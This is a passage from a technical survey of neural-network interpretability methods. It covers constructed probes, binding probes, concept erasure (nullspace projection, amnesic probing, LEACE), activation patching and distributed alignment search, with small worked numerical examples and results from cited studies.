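A tensor product fitted to a network's vectors can also replace the training of probes. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted the form used by DISCOVER, h ≈ WT + b, and derived several other methods from it. The linear probe for role j takes three steps:

1. Estimate the table as T̂ = W⁺(h − b), where W⁺ is a regularised pseudoinverse of W.
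2. Unbind the filler as f̂ = T̂u_j, where u_j is the unbinding vector for the role.
3. Score each candidate filler by its dot product with f̂.

In the previous section's example, unbinding the subject of "cats chase dogs" gave (2, 0, 1). The dot product of this result with the vector for "cats" is 5, and its dot product with the vector for "dogs", (1, 3, 0), is 2, so the probe outputs "cats". The steps are linear apart from the constant b, so they combine into an ordinary linear probe. The probes for subject and object use the same filler vectors and differ only in u_j.

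A sparse autoencoder needs one latent for each filler–role pair. The encoder weights for filler f in role j are (W⁺)ᵀ(u_j ⊗ f), and the decoder is the pseudoinverse of the encoder.

Activation patching copies an activation vector from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another, which is equivalent to adding the difference between the two vectors. If the prompts differ only in the subject, this difference should be W((f_new − f_old) ⊗ r_subject), so it can be computed without running the model on the first prompt.

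Zhang and McCoy tested these constructions on two kinds of data. They trained three types of recurrent network to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. On average, the fitted vectors had a substitution accuracy of 99.97% and explained 94% of the variance.

They also used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 nouns and five verbs. The fit explained at least 90% of the variance in three sentence-embedding models, and 64% to 74% in the full-stop vectors of Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B.

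The constructed probes usually came close to trained ones, but not always. These examples include the largest gaps in either direction, with accuracies in per cent:

| Network | Property | Trained probe | Constructed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, reversing | First number | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| LSTM, copying | Fifth number | 85.1 | 71.7 |
| LSTM, reversing | First number | 65.9 | 75.6 |
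| ModernBERT | Subject | 99.3 | 89.6 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Subject | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Object | 99.9 | 98.3 |

For the LSTM that reversed sequences, the constructed probe beat the trained one by almost ten points. Since both are linear, the trained probe had not reached the best linear solution. Neither probe could reliably recover the first number, although the LSTM's decoder reproduced nearly every sequence from the fitted vectors. The decoder could therefore use information in the vectors that these linear probes could not extract.

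The constructed autoencoders explained 92% to 99% of the variance. This is hard to interpret, because for Qwen3-8B the autoencoder explained 99% while the underlying tensor product explained only 71%. The difference must come from the exact values of the latents, since the tensor product records only which pairs are present. Zhang and McCoy don't report how many of the 159 latents are active at once. If many are, the autoencoder could reconstruct the vectors well without a sparse code.

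The patching prompts required the model to name the subject of an earlier sentence. Constructed and ordinary patches had almost identical effects across layers and tokens, with correlations of at least 0.9998 in the three language models. This is good evidence that changing the subject adds a predictable difference to the activations.

It is weaker evidence that the model uses the same filler vector for a noun in every role. The sentence models used at least 128 filler dimensions for 82 words and four role dimensions for three roles. W could therefore assign an unrelated vector to each word–role pair, as in the previous section's example with 300 nouns. The number sequences also had more filler and role dimensions than they needed. As with the trilinear Othello probe, the factorisation itself did not rule anything out here.

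Zhang and McCoy addressed this in a smaller experiment by leaving some pairs out of the fitting. On number sequences, explained variance fell from 95% to 93% when a sequence contained one of those pairs. If all six positions contribute equally, losing one entirely would remove about a sixth of the variance, so the fit must have predicted much of the held-out pair from its parts.

For the sentence-embedding models, explained variance fell from 97% to 95%. But a model that used almost the same vector for a noun in either role would produce a similar result. The paper doesn't compare the fit with that of a bag-of-words code, and it doesn't include this experiment for the three language models.

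All the sentences share one template, so the fitted roles could represent either grammar or position, as in McCoy and colleagues' held-out tests. Zhang and McCoy leave sentences with varying structure to future work.

### Which attribute belongs to which entity

Ordinary text may have no fixed list of roles. "Anna lives in Peru and Ben lives in Kenya" mentions two people and two countries, and a reader has to work out who lives where. Probes for names and countries can detect all four items without showing how they pair up.

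Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that language models solve this by adding a tag to the vectors of items that belong together. They called these tags "binding ID" vectors (the "ID" vectors from the first section). In a simple version, the vectors for "Anna" and "Peru" each contain the tag (1, 0), and those for "Ben" and "Kenya" contain (0, 1). The dot product of two tags is 1 for a correct pair and 0 for an incorrect one. In a real model, a name and its matching country may have different tags, so a probe can use a bilinear score, xᵀHy. Here x and y are the activation vectors of the two items, and H is a matrix that picks out and compares their tags.

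Feng, Russell and Steinhardt built on this in 2024 with propositional probes. Ordinary probes identify the people and attributes in a text, and a binding score matches each person to their attributes to produce statements such as "Anna lives in Peru". They developed the probes on simple templates and tested them on the same information rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish, which makes it harder for the probes to rely on a template's wording.

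Binding probes need baselines that use only word order, like the rule that links each word to the next in the tree experiments. In the sentence about Anna and Ben, matching each country to the nearest preceding name gives the right answer, and so does matching names to countries in order. Both rules fail on "Ben, unlike Anna, who lives in Peru, lives in Kenya", because the nearest name before "Kenya" is "Anna" and the first name belongs with the second country.

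## Testing whether the network uses what the probe finds

A probe could match every name in a text to the right country even if the network never used these pairings. Testing whether the network uses them requires intervening on its activations, and such interventions have some of the same problems as probes, including excess capacity and confounds.

### Properties a task does not need

It is tempting to assume that a network would not encode a property without using it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained recurrent networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the answer. Other networks learned from equally many pairs with mixed tenses. Probes then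 read the tense of new sentences from both kinds of network. Ravichander and colleagues did the same for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. For a network that averages its vectors over the sentence, the probes' accuracies in per cent were:

| Property | Mixed training data | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

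Holding a property constant in the training data made almost no difference to probe accuracy, for which chance is 50%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When a network trained on the full dataset started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The control data was imperfect, because the automatic tense labels matched the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time.

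A second experiment used an artificial task whose requirements are known exactly. The network had to decide whether two strings of up to 30 letters, each a or b, began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, somewhere after the first letter. After training on 20,000 pairs, the network answered every new pair correctly. A probe given the network's vectors was 90.3% accurate at predicting whether a string contained c, compared with 50.2% for always guessing the more common answer.

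The network may not have learned to encode c. Random layers preserve much of their input, and this task did not reward the network for discarding the letter. Smaller networks retained less information about it.

Ravichander and colleagues also tried to remove c from the network through training. A second classifier learned to detect c, while the network learned to make that classifier fail. The classifier ended up no better than chance, but a new probe still detected c at least 94.5% of the time, more often than before. A classifier's failure to detect information is therefore poor evidence that the network no longer contains it.

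### Deleting a property from the activations

Another approach leaves the network's weights alone and deletes the property from its activations. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection for this purpose in 2020. For a property with two values, it works as follows.

1. Train a linear probe with weights w for the property.
2. Replace every activation vector h with h − (wᵀh/‖w‖²)w, which gives every input the same score on that probe.
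3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing.

The earlier example with shared noise, where the activations are (s + n, n) and the ideal weights are (1, −1), shows what can go wrong. Let the signal s be +1 for plural and −1 for singular. Removing the direction of the weights turns (s + n, n) into (s/2 + n, s/2 + n), which spreads the signal to unit 2, where it wasn't present before. If the noise is normally distributed with variance 1, a new probe still gets 69% right. The second round removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves (0, 0), so it deletes the noise as well. If the network used n for something else, its output would change for a reason unrelated to grammatical number.

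Elazar and colleagues built amnesic probing on this method in 2021. They deleted a property from BERT's activations, ran the rest of the network, and measured how much worse it predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. If both deletions do equal damage, losing the property can't explain the damage. In a second control, they tested whether the model's predictions recovered when they gave it back the correct labels and retrained its final step.

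Deleting part-of-speech information harmed word prediction far more than deleting random directions did, but deleting information about phrase boundaries made little difference. The amount of harm did not correlate with probe accuracy, so a property that a probe can easily read may matter little to the model's predictions.

The random-direction control deletes the same number of directions as the probe-based test, but it does not match how much the deletion changes the activations. In a layer of 768 units, 100 random directions account for about 13% of the variance on average. The 100 directions that a series of probes selects may account for much more, in which case deleting them would do more damage regardless of what they encode. A fairer control would delete random directions with the same total variance.

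### Erasure in one step

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE, a closed-form method that does not require a series of probes. It relies on the fact that if the average activation vector is the same for every value of the label, no linear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy than one that ignores the activations.

The proof replaces each vector with the average for its label. This can't raise a linear probe's average loss, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores. If all the averages are equal, the probe now gives every input the same scores, so it does no better than a probe that ignores its input.

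Among linear edits (with a constant allowed) that meet the condition, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations. For a label with two values, it computes

h′ = h − [wᵀ(h − μ)]a,

where μ is the average activation vector, a is the covariance of each unit with the label, and w = Σ⁻¹a/(aᵀΣ⁻¹a), with Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. Up to scale, w holds the weights of the best least-squares probe, and a is its activation pattern. The edit therefore reads the property with the probe's weights but subtracts it along the activation pattern. In the example, w is (1, −1) and a is (1, 0), so (s + n, n) becomes (n, n). The signal disappears in one step and the noise survives.

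LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose a unit is always 0 for singular subjects but −1 or +1, equally often, for plural ones. The unit's average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE changes nothing, yet a later layer could detect plurals by squaring the unit's value. A later layer may also recover the property from other tokens, which is why Belrose and colleagues also apply LEACE at every layer in turn.

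Kumar and colleagues argued in 2022 that removal methods inherit the errors of the probes they rely on. Even when the property is fully present and linearly readable, a probe tends to give weight to other features that help separate the training data. Deleting the probe's direction can then leave some of the property in place and destroy features that the network needs for its task. In the example, the first round of projection left some of the property in place, and the second destroyed features that the network needed.

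LEACE avoids that failure, but it doesn't remove confounding in the data. In the earlier example of a layer that records only the length of statements, the true statements are shorter on average, so erasing "truth" from the layer erases length. If the network uses length, its output will change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it uses truth.

### Swapping values between inputs

Deletion can leave the network with activations that fit neither value of the property. Activation patching instead copies a value from another input. For a single direction v of length 1, it takes four steps.

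1. Run the network on a base input and store its activation vector, h_b.
2. Run it on a source input and store h_s.
3. Compute ĥ = h_b + (vᵀh_s − vᵀh_b)v, which has the source's value along v and the base's values in every perpendicular direction.
4. Continue the base run with ĥ in place of h_b.

Distributed alignment search learns which directions to swap, starting from an algorithm that the network might implement. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the 2023 paper on the method, uses an alignment that assigns each of the algorithm's variables to a set of network variables, with a function that translates their values.

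Suppose the task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm might compute whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compare the two results. If both pairs match in the base input, the answer is yes. If the left pair doesn't match in the source input, copying the left-pair result from the source into the base should change the answer to no.

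Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the swap as

ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D)Wh_b + DWh_s].

W is an invertible matrix that changes the coordinates, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that selects the coordinates to copy. The search keeps the network frozen and adjusts W until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. Its score, the interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps for which the outputs match.

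The edits described earlier to roles and fillers in GPT-OSS, boards in OthelloGPT and the latents of sparse autoencoders also changed activations to change the output. Distributed alignment search goes further and uses the effect on the output to choose what to change. This removes one weakness of probes, since a direction with no effect can't score well, but the search favors any direction that has the intended effect.

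### The dispute over silent pathways

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that a swap can produce the right output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Three units are enough to show how. For an input x of 1 or −1, let units 1 and 3 both equal x and let unit 2 always be 0. The output is 2h₂ + h₃. The network therefore outputs x, and it gets x from unit 3. Unit 1 is disconnected, because it doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 is dormant, because it could affect the output but never varies. These are the results of patching a base with x = 1 from a source with x = −1:

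| Direction patched | Patched vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

The last patch combines two directions that have no effect on the output when patched separately. It takes the difference between the inputs, as recorded in unit 1, and writes half of it to unit 2, which passes it on to the output. The output is exactly what patching unit 3 would give, even though unit 3 still holds its old value. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) formally states the general point that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

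Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in GPT-2. They proposed removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patching again. Here that leaves only unit 2, and the effect disappears.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this notion of an illusion is too broad, because it can also rule out intuitive explanations that researchers would want to keep. They attributed the illusions in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches.

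A layer with two units illustrates part of their reply. Suppose both units equal x and the output depends only on unit 2. The natural direction for x is (1, 1)/√2, and half of its squared length lies in unit 1, which does not affect the output. Patching along this direction from a source with x = −1 into an input with x = 1 turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1), exactly the source's vector. A direction is therefore not suspect merely because it overlaps with units that do not affect the output. The problem in the three-unit example is that the patch activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

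The disagreement matters less for claims about control, because the patch through unit 2 changes the output as well as any other patch does. But the claim that the network normally stores x in units 1 and 2 and reads it from there is false.

A patch can mislead even when the pathway it acts through is not dormant. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine an ordinary English language model with one extra unit that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. Suppose this unit is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", while a separate direction for number is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. The model writes "are" if the number value is positive and "is" otherwise. The (gender, number) values are (−2, −1) for "man" and (2, −1) for "woman". Patching "woman" into "man" along (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 1), so the model writes "are". Patching "man" into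 "woman" gives (0, −3), so it writes "is". The model seems to use plural verbs for women, although gender has no influence on its verbs.

In this simple case, a swap between two women would expose the false rule, because the verb would remain "is". Tests should therefore include swaps that leave the variable unchanged. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that distributed alignment search also finds such parasite features in real models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The linear maps they used were only slightly more flexible than rotations.

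Their definition requires the two directions to be causally independent in normal operation. They acknowledge that causal independence is hard to define for a neural network and offer sufficient conditions rather than a full definition, so calling a feature a parasite still takes some judgement.

### The capacity of alignment maps

A linear map W can only rotate or stretch the activation space. If networks encode some variables nonlinearly, it makes sense to allow nonlinear maps too, as long as they are invertible. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network under five assumptions:

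- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activation vectors at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to line up with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof resembles the argument about memorising probes. Since each vector identifies its input, a sufficiently flexible map can handle every combination of base and source separately, sending each to a vector that produces the required output. Such a map exists even for algorithms the network has never implemented. The theorem doesn't show that training would find this map, or that it would work on new inputs.

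Sutter and colleagues therefore tested how accurate trained maps are in practice, using the task with two pairs of objects and small MLPs with three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply at the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons separate there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. In networks with random weights, the best of five runs with the most flexible map exceeded 80% accuracy.

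However, no map did much better than 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object and computes the rest in one step. A nonlinear map could fit over 99% of 1,000 training swaps, but no more than 55% of 1.28 million. Practical maps therefore have limited capacity, as probes do, and the amount of training data affects what they can memorise.

The same study includes a test with a known answer. The condition "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)", so a network can compute it either way. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the first method and others to use the second. In the relevant layer, linear maps scored almost perfectly for the method that a network used, and about 75% or 65% for the other. Nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly for both, so their scores could not identify which method the network used.

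Sutter and colleagues tested language models on indirect object identification. A model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that could not do the task.

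These results depended on using the same names in the training and test sentences, although the sentences themselves differed. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that did not occur in training, they found no alignment for a random model with 410 million parameters, while the trained version of the same model reached 100%. The map for the random model had presumably learned something specific to the names, much as a probe can memorise the tags of individual words. Sutter and colleagues write in the main text that the map fails on new names, but their appendix shows that this happened only for the random model. The result is therefore more encouraging than the main text suggests, because testing on unseen names distinguished the trained model from the random one even with a very flexible map.

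Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the problem to an older one in philosophy. Early accounts held that a physical system runs a program if some mapping links the system's states to the program's. Critics replied that such mappings are so easy to find that almost any system would count as running almost any program. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging mappings by how well they support generalisation and prediction, which fits the results on new names.

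Restricting maps to linear ones reduces the capacity problem but doesn't remove it. For the model with 410 million parameters, Sutter and colleagues swapped a 512-dimensional subspace of the 1,024-dimensional space. Choosing that subspace involves 512 × 512, or about 262,000, free numbers. Linear maps came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained, but they sometimes scored higher than the model did, so they may have learned part of the task. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks can help here too, and Arora and colleagues applied them to interventions in 2024.

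### Activations outside the normal range

A swap can also create a combination of values that no input would produce. Suppose a layer's activation vectors fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2·r from the origin and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates can produce a vector outside the normal range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes.

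They also give an example in which such a vector misleads. Four units feed three units in the next layer:

ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5), ReLU(h₂ − 0.5) and ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network answers A if the sum of the three is positive and B otherwise. There are two inputs of each class. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the patch adds this to the vectors of class B:

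| Input | Activation vector | Next layer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, first, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, but the first does so through the third unit of the next layer, which no ordinary input activates. The effect vanishes if one moves the patched vector to the nearest point between the two A vectors, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the normal range. This test isn't decisive, because the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A vectors. Its sum is 0, so the network doesn't classify it as A. Averages of normal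 vectors may therefore not behave like normal vectors.

A patch can also have effects that the test inputs don't reveal. In an extension of the example, a context signal is too weak to make the unpatched network give a third answer, but it does so after the patch. Tests without that signal would show only the expected change.

Interventions often push activations outside their normal range. Grant and colleagues examined a patch that adds an average difference, the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search in a language model with 7 billion parameters. All three produced activations that differed from ordinary ones more than ordinary ones differ from each other. This doesn't necessarily make the corresponding findings wrong, because a claim about the output can still hold if the difference has no effect on later layers.

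To keep patched activations closer to normal, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to distributed alignment search that pulls each patched vector towards the average of ordinary vectors with the intended values. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty did this without lowering accuracy. On artificial data, maps trained with a version of the penalty also transferred better to classes they had not seen. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller departures from normal activations don't guarantee that a patch avoids unusual pathways. The penalty also wouldn't necessarily prevent parasite features, whose steering direction is already active on ordinary inputs.

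### What a success or a failure shows

A successful swap shows that the chosen part of the activations can produce the predicted change on the inputs tested. A failed swap shows less, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Suppose two units both record whether the subject is plural, with 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and the model writes a plural verb if their sum exceeds 0.5. Copying unit 1 from a plural sentence into a singular one gives (1, 0), and the verb becomes plural. Copying it from a singular sentence into a plural one gives (0, 1), and the verb stays plural. The swap succeeds in only one direction, although the model uses both units in the same way. Deleting unit 1 from a plural sentence also has no effect, but deleting both units makes the verb singular.

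Deletion also has the opposite weakness, since it may change the output by damaging something else. A specific change is more convincing evidence that the model uses the property than a general loss of accuracy. If deleting grammatical number makes a model confuse "is" with "are" but doesn't affect its choice of nouns, damage to unrelated information is an unlikely explanation. Ravichander and colleagues draw a similar distinction for properties suppressed during training. If the model still does its task, it didn't need the property, but if the model fails, the property may or may not have been important.

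A network can use a property that it doesn't need. In another version of the task with strings, Ravichander and colleagues inserted c into both strings whenever they began with the same letter, so a network could answer perfectly from either c or the first letters. Even if it still answered correctly after someone deleted c from its activations, it might rely on c when c is present. Changing the input is more informative here than changing the activations. A researcher can insert c into two strings that begin with different letters and see which answer the network gives.
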